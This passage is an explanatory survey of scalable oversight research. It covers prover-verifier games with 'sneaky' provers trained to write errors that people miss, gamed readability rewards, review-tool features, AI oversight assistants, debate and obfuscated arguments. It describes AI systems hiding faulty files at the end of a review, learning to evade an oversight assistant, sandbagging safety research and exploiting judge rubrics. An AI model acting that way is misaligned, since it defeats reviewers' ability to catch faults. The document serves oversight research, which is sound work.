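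The prover's reward depends on V′, the score of a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- If V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, includes a problem in which Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. The prover might write the four solutions below. The scores are invented, but the two wrong answers come from OpenAI's examples of sneaky solutions.

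| Solution | Score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, with clear steps | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 75, because Shawna's age is "3 × 5 = 15" | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 36, because "5 × 9 = 36" | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 45, with rambling steps | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The last solution is correct, but the verifier gives it a low score, so the helpful prover gets no more reward for it than for a wrong one. This pushes the helpful prover to write clearly. In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions like the one that ends in 75, so the sneaky prover has to find a different kind of error. OpenAI's examples show this progression. The multiplication error comes from the first round and is easy to spot. The answer of 75 comes from the third round. That solution multiplies correctly throughout but uses the wrong number for Aliya's age.

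Kirchner and colleagues wanted the game to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any similar prover could write. They proved that an idealized version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, has both properties at any equilibrium, meaning any point where neither side could do better by changing its strategy. The proof does not cover real models, and the researchers could test the verifier against only a few kinds of attack.

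The game also worked only under some conditions. Verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover gave similar results. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. When the reward put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions seemed to drift into different styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without checking any arithmetic.

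### What people could check

In the main human test, 75 judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The researchers dropped four judges for doing no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

For comparison, OpenAI also trained the large model for correctness alone. Its solutions became longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the highly trained model as when judging those from a less trained one. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful. A penalty on length pushes a model towards dense text instead.

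Over the rounds of the game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's. On the problem about Shawna's father, the original model wrote two sentences and gave Shawna's age as 3² = 9. This is correct, but it doesn't show that Aliya is 3 and Shawna is three times as old. After five rounds, the solution had nine sentences and stated each fact before using it.

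The game raised accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness training, which implies that the original model scored about 40%. The legibility tax was therefore about 20 percentage points. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, so the comparison depends partly on when each kind of training ended.

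There is much less evidence about how well people judge sneaky solutions, and it comes from a pilot study with ten judges. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Their accuracy was fairly high but fell over the rounds. If that decline is real, errors that were harder for the verifier to detect were also harder for people. That would support using a small model in place of a person, but it would also mean that the game trains a model to write errors that people miss. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different instructions, so a developer who released it would need to be confident that ordinary use could not trigger the sneaky role.

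The main study shows that people can judge the work of a model trained to help them, but it is still unclear whether they could judge the work of a model trying to mislead them. The judges could also probably have solved many of these problems themselves in 45 seconds, whereas someone overseeing difficult work often has only the model's text to rely on.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this "legibility tax", the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be easier to check, arose partly because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to justify it to a reader. They suggested training a second model to turn the first one's working into a readable proof. This would also avoid the risk that training pressure on the original reasoning teaches a model to hide its intentions.

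Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then stopped changing it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution. In its faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. If v′ is the verifier's score, rescaled so that each group of translations has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the faithful translator's reward is

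- −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if v′ is zero or below,
- v′ if v′ is above zero and the solver was right,
- −v′ if v′ is above zero and the solver was wrong.

The last line is meant to discourage the translator from making wrong answers convincing, but it only partly works. With four translations in a group, v′ can't exceed about 1.7, so a convincing translation of a wrong answer always loses less than an unconvincing one, which loses 2. The verifier therefore has to provide the protection against wrong answers.

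Kim and Lee proved that at any equilibrium of an idealized version of this game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all the translator's correct translations and rejects every text with a wrong answer. But they call a translation "faithful" if only its final answer matches the solver's, so the translator could give an argument that played no part in how the solver reached that answer. This matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to know why an agent changed a test, though not to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct.

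In the experiments, the solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion.

| System | Correct answers on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, which is unsurprising because the translator only has to copy the answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The ordinary game also did much worse in Kim and Lee's experiments than in OpenAI's. Their version differed in several ways, and they acknowledge that it may have done worse because the model could not reason before writing its proof.

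The paper does not test whether people find the translations easier to check, and one of its examples gives reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition, 42 + 126. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same steps and gives the answer as 126. A reader can tell which is right only by noticing that the question is about the total and doing the addition. Before the training, the faithful translator's version was longer but included the addition.

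The translator's output would matter a lot to the engineer at the online shop. If it wrote an explanation of the payment code, she would be checking the explanation and would have to trust that it matched the code. If it rewrote the code more clearly, the shop could use automated tests to compare the two versions on thousands of orders, then run the clearer version and discard the original.

### Rewarding readability directly

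A developer can also skip the game and directly reward features that usually make text readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for keeping a model's reasoning in one language. In a test on a small model, the reasoning mixed languages more and more without this reward, but its language stayed consistent when the reward was used. The reward left performance on mathematics about the same and made coding slightly worse, so there was a small legibility tax here too. However, reasoning written entirely in English can still leave out steps that the reader needs.

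It is also easy for code to score well on measures of readability without being easier to understand. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) counts code as readable if it has many comments, conventional names and few branching paths. A comment that says "return None" above a line that returns None raises the comment count but adds no information. Splitting one function into ten reduces the branching in each, but the reader has to jump between them to follow what the code does.

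An AI judge with a list of criteria can take more into account, but a model can exploit the list. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) trained a model to write scientific abstracts that matched requirements such as the research area and the organism studied. One output was a single short sentence that mentioned or implied every required item. It scored 8 out of 8 because the judge checked each item separately, though nobody would accept it as an abstract. AI judges may also judge quality poorly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges underrated expert human writing relative to fluent text from models, so training on their scores would make a model's writing worse.

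That study derived its reward from texts by experts instead. It also rewarded the model for coming closer to human writing in sentence length, paragraphs and use of semicolons. This made the model's writing more like human writing in these respects without lowering its score on the main reward, but text can match human writing in all of them and still be impossible to follow.

A penalty on needless density would be the reverse of the length penalty that Clark and colleagues tested. It could target stacked nouns or rare word sequences, for example. A model could most easily avoid such a penalty by adding padding. OpenAI's prover padded its work to an extreme, though for a different reason, when its verifier was too small. It began the problem about Shawna's father with sentences such as "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels," and concluded that somebody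 had paid 385 dollars. A density penalty alone would not discourage such writing, because each sentence contains very little information.

### Rewarding solutions that others can finish

A more demanding reward depends on whether someone else can use the work. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, cut off a model's solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a smaller model finish it. The reward was

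reward = 0.1 × answer + format + transfer

Here "answer" is 1 if the first model's own answer is correct, "transfer" is 1 if the smaller model reaches the correct answer, and each is otherwise 0. "Format" is a reward for formatting the response properly. A solution that another model can finish therefore counts ten times as much as a correct answer.

| Mathematics test | Trained for correctness alone | Trained with the transfer reward |
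|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% |

Accuracy went up on all four tests, so there was no tax. On MATH-500, the model also reached the same accuracy in about 2.5 times fewer training steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a combined reward led to reasoning from which an outside verifier could more reliably reach the same answer, with no loss of accuracy. The size of the tax in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment therefore probably depended on their method as well as on any real conflict between accuracy and clarity.

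A model could earn the transfer reward by stating the answer in its first few lines, so that the smaller model only has to copy it. Roytburg and colleagues suggest guarding against this with their measure of how evenly the help is spread through a text. The two models in Lee and colleagues' main experiment also both came from the Qwen2.5 family, so they may tend to use the same shortcuts. Lee and colleagues did not test whether people could finish the solutions.

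Being able to build on a solution also doesn't guarantee being able to find its faults. Suppose a developer hid the second half of the payment code an agent wrote for a shop, and rewarded the agent if another model could complete it. The agent would learn to make its plan clear in the first half. But if the plan overlooked banks that respond late, the other model might complete the code exactly as planned, and the shop would still charge some customers twice.

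### Whether people and small models have the same difficulties

All these uses of small models assume that what helps a small model also helps a person. Apart from Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, most of the evidence concerns whether code that is difficult for small models is also difficult for people.

In the most encouraging study, *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) recorded programmers' brain activity as they read clean and confusing code. Signs of confusion tended to appear where the code was hard for a language model to predict, and they were stronger where it was harder to predict.

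How closely a model's understanding of code matches a person's depends on who the person is. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 444 evaluations of Java code by 63 students and professional developers. The models matched the professionals fairly well but the students much less, and instructing a model to read like a student did not reliably help. A small verifier might therefore be a reasonable substitute for an experienced engineer but a poor one for a beginner.

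*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found a weaker match between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. It compared seven small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted what short functions would return, including some functions deliberately made hard to read. The difficulty of each task for people correlated with its difficulty for the four reasoning models at 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and for the other three models at 0.10 or less. The model with the highest correlation got only 3% to 6% of the answers right, so even that figure is weaker evidence of a match than it seems.

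Students and models differed more clearly when function names suggested the wrong purpose. The most experienced students scored 56%, compared with 40% on the original code, while the two strongest models lost 11 to 12 percentage points. The student groups were small, but experienced readers may have ignored the names and followed the logic. Training a model against a small verifier could therefore teach it to choose reassuring names, which would sway the verifier more than an expert.

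Reasoning that is useful for training a model isn't necessarily clear to people. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different versions of the same reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning helped three of them most. But in a survey of 100 people, it received the lowest ratings for clarity, averaging about 3.4 out of 5, while summaries, explanations and step-by-step solutions written by a program all scored above 4.2. The survey measured how clear the texts seemed and didn't test whether people could find errors in them.

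People are also less consistent checkers than programs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may make mistakes even when told exactly how to carry out a check. A wrong solution that a verifier would reliably reject may therefore still get past a tired reviewer.

### From arithmetic to software and research

A program can label every arithmetic solution as correct or wrong, but software has no equally reliable label. If none of the shop's 400 test orders involves a bank that answers late, code that charges customers twice when this happens counts as correct. The game would then reward the helpful prover for making that code convincing and train the verifier to accept it, so the fault could become harder to notice. A developer who used the game on software would need much better tests for training than for deciding later whether to accept a change.

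An arithmetic solution is also a short chain of steps that a reader can check one at a time, but a fault in software may lie in how two distant files interact, as in the shop's payment code. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that clearer steps help less with complicated arguments. On law-school logic puzzles, small monitors raised fewer false alarms when the reasoning was easier to build on, but they didn't catch more errors.

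Work that is easier to check can also be longer. The solution to the problem about Shawna's father grew from two sentences to nine, which hardly matters for one problem. But if clearer code made the overnight change 50% longer, the engineer would need about 25 hours to read it instead of nearly 17. She might understand each file better but get through fewer of them before noon.

Research is harder still, because often nobody knows the right answer during training. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on a variety of subjects with known answers would also write clearly about subjects without them, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this. A verifier might learn to check the calculations in a research report, but there is no answer key for teaching it to judge whether the experiment was worth doing.

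Advanced mathematics may be the most promising next step, because a proof checker can label even a new proof as valid or invalid. A developer could reward a model for writing an argument that lets a smaller model fill in missing steps of the formal proof. The developer would still have to test the arguments on mathematicians, since a smaller model might fill in the steps without grasping the idea behind them.

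## Product features that help people understand AI output

Most people who use a model can't retrain it, but they can change how its work is presented to them. The engineer at the online shop can ask the agent to explain the overnight change differently, and companies that sell review tools can build such requests into their products. These features address four obstacles, and the evidence that they help is uneven.

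| Obstacle | Feature | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Explainer documents | Practitioners' experience only |
| Missing context | Code changes in a logical order | One study of seven developers, plus better evidence that order affects attention |
| Dense wording | Simplified Technical English | Practitioners' experience only, though a large trial supports simpler text in general |
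| Behavior that is hard to picture | Diagrams and step-by-step displays | An experiment with school mathematics |
| Behavior that is hard to picture | Small simulations of software | Practitioners' experience only |
| False confidence | Quizzes before approval | Practitioners' experience only |
| False confidence | Questions that make people think first | Experiments with mixed results |
| False confidence | Marks showing what supports a text | An experiment in which the marks were always right |

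Three files from the overnight change show what each feature can do. In the raw difference, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```diff
bank/client.py
-  return wait_for_answer(payment, seconds=60)
+  return wait_for_answer(payment, seconds=10)

orders/checkout.py
-  show_error(order)
+  retry(order)

payments/retry.py
+  def retry(order):
+      if order.answer != "paid":
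+          charge(order)
```

The shop used to wait up to 60 seconds for the bank to answer and then show the customer an error. Now it waits 10 seconds and charges the customer again unless the bank has answered "paid." If the bank takes the money but answers after 12 seconds, the customer pays twice. Suppose the agent wrongly believes the bank hasn't taken the money if it hasn't answered, and the engineer hasn't thought about this yet.

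### Background before code

Litt has an agent write an explainer document about each code change. Litt's instructions for the agent, called *explain-diff*, specify four parts. The first describes the existing system and includes an introduction for beginners that other readers can skip. The second gives the main idea, with diagrams and a small example. The third, which Litt calls a "literate diff," goes through the code in a sensible order with prose between the snippets. The fourth is a quiz.

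For the shop, the example might be a customer who pays €40 while the bank's computers are overloaded. The old code showed an error and perhaps lost the sale, while the new code tries the payment again. The walkthrough would start in the checkout file, where the payment begins. The raw diff starts with the bank file only because it lists files alphabetically.

Litt reads the document first, sometimes on paper, and then still reads the raw diff. Litt reports that many coworkers find these documents valuable, but Litt works at Notion, whose product can display them.

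Willison passes on a similar tip from Nathan Baschez, who asks a model for two versions of its plan, a technical one for itself and an entertaining essay for him. This lets a person object before the model writes any code. But someone who approves the essay hasn't checked the technical plan, which the model will follow.

### The order of the files

The order of files in a code review affects which faults people find. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022) had developers review a code change and switched the positions of the faulty files for some of them. For one type of fault, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If 60% of reviewers would find such a fault in the first file, only about 35% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other type.

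*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 real changes. Of the files in first position, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. This small difference may have other causes, since alphabetical order also tends to sort files by type. But reviewers clearly gave each file less attention in larger changes. With each additional file, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%.

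Reviewers in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) complain that listing files alphabetically separates code from the tests that check it. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) instead presents a tool that orders changes by which function calls which. It starts with a function that no other changed function calls, then shows the functions it uses, even if they are in other files. In 15 changes the researchers inspected by hand, 58 of the 110 functions a reader needed in order to understand another one were in a different file. For the shop, this order would put the ten-second limit close to the second charge, which would make it easier for a reviewer to consider how they interact.

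Seven developers compared the tool with GitHub's usual display. It helped them orient themselves, but functions that appeared in several places confused them, and changes outside any function were easier to overlook. The study did not establish whether the tool would help them find more faults. The method also relies on calls between changed functions, but in the median change, calls connected only 30% of those functions.

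Cognition's *Devin Review* and CodeRabbit's *Introducing Change Stack* describe commercial tools that also group related changes. But *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of reviews on GitHub, concludes that no single order is best. One advantage of alphabetical order is that the agent has little control over it. An agent that chose the order could put a file last to avoid scrutiny, since people are least attentive at the end.

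### Controlled language

A controlled language restricts words and grammar to make text harder to misread. The aerospace industry developed Simplified Technical English for aircraft maintenance manuals, which many mechanics read in a second language. According to STEMG's *About ASD-STE100*, the standard has 53 writing rules and about 900 approved words, each with one meaning and one part of speech. It also lists about 1,200 words to avoid, with alternatives, and lets companies add their own technical terms.

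TechScribe's *ASD Simplified Technical English* gives examples of the language's rules. "Follow" can only mean "come after," so a manual has to say "Obey the safety instructions." Descriptive sentences can have at most 25 words, and writers can't use the present perfect tense. Several of these rules prevent problems that Clark and colleagues measured in AI text. For example, allowing each word only one part of speech rules out many nouns used as verbs.

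Clearer wording doesn't correct a mistake, however. If the agent's summary follows the standard, it states the agent's false belief about banks in a separate short sentence: "If there is no answer, the payment failed." The engineer can question that sentence more easily than a dense phrase, but it is worded just as confidently.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, recommends asking models to write this way, according to 恶人笔记's *AI大神Karpathy最新洞察*. If the result is too stiff, he suggests asking for 80% of the standard. *explain-diff* on skills.sh, adapted from Litt's instructions, combines the language with the explainer document.

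The best measurements concern simpler wording in general. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult texts in the original, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini, or in both. None had studied the subject they read about. Readers of the simplified version answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the original. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles and 3.8 for texts on aerospace and computer science.

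Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident, though they still got more than half of the answers wrong. An engineer who knows the subject may gain less from simplification because she needs less help with the vocabulary.

### Diagrams and simulations

Some AI behavior is hard to follow however it is described. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested other formats in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, randomly assigning each of 125 people to one of four formats. Each person checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, most with a planted error, and had to say which step was wrong.

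| Format of the solution | Error detection rate | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in highlighted steps | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Simplified program code, run step by step | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram of how the quantities are connected | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The diagram helped people find more errors in less time. The interactive formats also added color-coding and a summary of the problem, so the diagram may not account for all of the improvement. All four formats were generated from the same marked-up solution, so any error in the text also appeared in the diagram. When an agent draws a diagram of its own code, the two can differ, and a diagram that shows correct logic would hide a fault in the code.

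Litt also builds what he calls micro-worlds, small programs for exploring how a system behaves. One was a debugger for stepping back and forth through a program's execution. In another, he moved a personal website to a new framework by clicking through the steps, with the old and new sites side by side. This gave him an understanding similar to what he would have gained by doing the work by hand, in much less time.

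For the shop, the agent could make a page with a slider for how long the bank takes to answer. But if the page uses its own simplified copy of the payment logic, it will probably include the agent's mistaken belief about banks too. With the slider at 12 seconds, the page would show one successful charge. After seeing the system appear to work, the engineer might trust it more than before.

### Quizzes and questions that slow people down

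Litt won't send code to colleagues without passing the five-question quiz at the end of the explainer, and applies the same rule when reviewing theirs. Litt calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because work with agents can easily outpace a person's understanding.

Someone guessing at random on five four-option questions would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts. But one user of Litt's instructions found that the correct answer was always the longest, so they could pass without reading the questions. Another noticed that the correct answer was usually the second option. A third user's revised version shuffles the options and keeps them similar in length.

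Better options don't help if the agent has misunderstood its own code. Suppose the quiz asks how many times the shop charges a customer when the bank takes the money but responds only after 12 seconds. If the agent expects "once" and the engineer correctly answers "twice," the quiz will mark her wrong, and she may well conclude that she misunderstood the code.

Another approach, which designers call a cognitive forcing function, is to ask people a question before they accept an AI system's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got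 no questions.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered "what if" questions, but neither group differed reliably from people who were given no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the accuracy result reversed, and assumption questions were linked to less accurate feedback. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either kind of question helps.

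Participants rated both questions together as most helpful, but the combination did not make them the most accurate. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to which questions to build into a product.

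### Marks that show what supports a text

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a sidebar that lists a text's sources and shows how much evidence supports it, for example "5/5" claims verified. They call this provenance density. Each of 81 participants read three short, well-written summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing, some of them fabricated. One summary had no mark, one had a "Made with AI" banner and one had the sidebar. Participants rated how factual each summary was from 0 to 10.

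| What readers saw | Average rating, fabricated | Average rating, true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Evidence sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a mark, readers couldn't tell true summaries from fabricated ones. With the sidebar, the gap between the two was very large (d = 1.82). The topics may explain part of this gap, because the only fabricated summary with a sidebar was about matcha.

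Because the researchers set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right, the experiment didn't measure how much a wrong mark would mislead people. Readers without a mark had almost no basis for their ratings, so a wrong sidebar could plausibly have moved those ratings just as far in the wrong direction.

An automatic sidebar would often be wrong. The score that Zhang and colleagues propose is

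score = (1 − c) × tanh(S / 5)

where c is the share of contradicting pairs when a model answers the same question five times, and S is the total support from web sources. The function tanh rises quickly and then levels off at 1. Each source counts for its reputation times the cube of how well it matches the claim. The support for each claim, raised to the power 1.2, is then added to the total. For four claims with two perfect sources each, S is about 9.2 and tanh(S / 5) is 0.95. If two of the ten pairs of answers contradict each other, the score falls to 0.76.

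A fifth claim with no support would leave S unchanged, so this score doesn't penalize one invented claim in an otherwise well-sourced text, although a count of verified claims would reveal it. Popular misconceptions also have plenty of sources. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the score separated true answers from false ones in 200 AI answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Source support alone reached 0.47 and the full score reached 0.54. The check for contradictions did best, at 0.60, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

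### Explanations that are clear and wrong

The explainer, the simulation and the quiz may all indicate that the shop charges a customer again only if the first payment failed. The same agent made all three, so their agreement adds very little evidence that this is true. The engineer needs checks that depend on the code itself.

The simplest feature is a link from each claim to the exact lines cited to support it. The revised version of Litt's instructions calls for such references and for separating observed facts from interpretation. Here the link would lead to `if order.answer != "paid"`. The engineer can see that this condition is also true when there is no answer, which is not the same as a failed payment. The link only shows her where to look, so she still has to read the line to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

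A runnable example requires less skill at reading code. The slider page could call the shop's real functions and use a test bank that takes the money at once but answers after the delay set on the slider. The engineer writes down what she expects before she moves the slider. With a 4-second delay, she predicts one charge and gets one. With a 12-second delay, she predicts one again, but the page shows two charges totaling €80.

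It matters that she chose the delay, because the agent would probably have picked examples it had already thought of. The test bank also has to behave like a real one, which the code can't guarantee, so she should base it on the shop's payment records.

She sends the change back, and the agent replaces the condition:

```diff
  def retry(order):
-     if order.answer != "paid":
+     if bank_status(order) == "not charged":
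          charge(order)
```

The code now checks with the bank whether the first payment went through. The engineer runs the example again with delays of 4 and 12 seconds, and then with a bank that takes the money but never responds. The customer pays only once each time, so the engineer approves this part of the change. The explainer had made her curious about the ten-second limit, but she found the fault by running the code.

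### Features that protect the overseer's judgment

Even good features help only if reviewers still have the attention and skill to use them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI reduces both, so better explanations alone can't solve the problem. Their position paper lists six groups of measures. The shop examples are invented but based on measures in the paper.

| Group | Example for the shop |
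|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The engineer writes down how the shop should treat a late answer before she sees the agent's proposal. |
| Decision design | The agent may correct spelling on its own but needs approval to change anything that charges customers. |
| Monitoring | The shop checks whether she spends less time on reviews while approving just as much. |
| Training | She practices without AI, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, and learns which errors to expect from the agent. |
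| Workload | She takes breaks and alternates between reviewing and other work. |
| Roles | The person who approves a change doesn't benefit from its approval. |

The first measure would have been especially useful here. If the engineer had written "ask the bank before charging again," she could have checked the code against her own rule instead of against the agent's description of the code. The advantage of breaks, rotation and separate roles is that they work even when she is too tired to notice that her judgment has slipped.

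Mitchell and colleagues drew on research about automation but did not test this combination of measures. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer who knows she is being timed might just leave the page open longer.

### What the features cost

Explanations take effort as well as time. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 students read six short Java programs, three of them with help from an AI chat. Every few seconds a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button. People respond more slowly when their minds are busy. Responses were 11.2% slower with AI help, even after the researchers excluded the periods when students were typing, but the students didn't rate the work as any harder.

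Quiz scores were high with or without AI, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI would help with harder programs. The extra effort might have been useful if, for example, students were comparing the explanation with the code. But some said they skimmed the code or read the explanation instead of the code, which is risky when the explanation may be wrong.

The engineer also has to finish before noon. If the 140 files form about 40 groups like the one above, and each explainer takes five minutes, the explainers would take 200 minutes. Reading all the code takes about 1,000 minutes, so if she does both, the explainers save time only if they cut the time she spends reading code by more than 20%. Zhou and colleagues' diagrams saved about 10%, and people read those instead of the plain text. Explainers could still be worth the time if they helped her find more faults.

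She can't read everything, so she might spend half an hour on each of the five groups that charge customers or delete records, or two and a half hours in total. She would check those groups using runnable examples and her own predictions, and rely on tests for the rest. This works only if those five groups are the dangerous ones, which she can't learn from an explainer for each group. To find out, she would need an overview of the whole change or a tool that searches it for problems.

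## Leaving the checking to other AI systems

A tool that searches the overnight change for problems would most likely be another AI system. People may not need to understand the work if AI systems they have good reason to trust can check it, much as mathematicians already rely on proof checkers. This possibility is the strongest challenge to the claim that human comprehension limits oversight.

How far this goes depends on what the AI checker does and who makes the decision.

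| Arrangement | Who decides | What a person still has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds problems and shows them to a person | The person | Each reported problem, and what the search covered |
| AI systems argue before a human judge | The person | The narrow claim the argument comes down to, and why it settles the rest |
| AI approves work alone | The AI system | What counts as acceptable work, and the evidence that the reviewer catches faults |

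### Assistants that search for problems

An oversight assistant is a model trained to help people examine another AI system. Supporters point out that many oversight tasks need a long search but only a short check. It might take millions of attempts to find a request that makes a coding agent insert malware, but anyone who has the request can run it and look at the result. A program can often score such findings, so developers can train the assistant on verifiable rewards. They can then use more computing power to train the assistant further and run longer searches, while people read only what the searches find.

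Early results suggest that an AI system used to check others doesn't have to be as capable overall as the best models. In 2024 Choi and co-authors trained a model with 8 billion parameters to describe what individual neurons respond to. Its descriptions scored higher than those of the much larger GPT-4, based on how well another model could use them to predict the neurons' activity. This matters because by the time a general-purpose chatbot is good enough to oversee today's systems, there may be stronger systems to oversee.

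For the online shop, an assistant could run the payment code against a simulated bank 50,000 times and show the engineer one run in which a customer pays twice. In that run, code in a file the engineer never opened deletes the payment record before the bank responds. She only has to understand that run. But if the assistant finds nothing, she needs to know what it tried. If the simulated bank always responded within a second, the 50,000 runs didn't test what happens when the bank responds late.

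The main objection is that the proposal assumes the overseen system is not working against its overseers. A capable model could learn which problems the assistant detects and avoid only those, especially if developers train the model on the assistant's verdicts. Using the assistant only for audits would give the model less opportunity to learn the assistant's weaknesses, but the findings would then do less to improve the model.

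Supporters reply that a strong enough assistant would catch such deception. They add that an assistant can be much smaller than the system it examines, which makes it less likely to have hidden aims. Its smaller size is a reason to trust its honesty, but not its ability to detect deception by a larger model. Some faults also can't be checked quickly. If an agent deliberately did mediocre safety research, an expert might read all of it and still not know whether the agent had held back. The case for oversight assistants is therefore much stronger for accidental faults than for deliberate ones.

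### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, a person decides which answer is right, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute. One model might say that the shop's new code can charge a customer twice, and the other might deny it. They could then narrow the disagreement to whether the payment record still exists after 20 seconds, which the engineer can look up in one line of code. She also has to see why that line settles the larger question, or a debater could win by being right about something irrelevant.

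*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate could become too long for a person to follow, or that the judge might be unable to reason about either the truth or a sophisticated lie. It proposes that the models resolve their disagreement together, as in mediation, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a person catching a mistake. But if both models wrongly assume that a bank has taken no money because it hasn't replied, they won't disagree about it, and neither debate nor collaboration will reveal the mistake.

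### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the judge. A debater can support a false claim with an argument so long that neither side can easily find the flaw, even if both know there is one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

The standard example is about prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime because no number from 2 to 92 divides it, and splits this into ten claims, one for each range of about ten numbers. The claim about the last range is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. The opponent can discover this by trying every number in each range. But if the number being tested has several hundred digits, the opponent can quickly test that it isn't prime, yet has no publicly known fast way to find what divides it. The opponent then knows that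 one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which.

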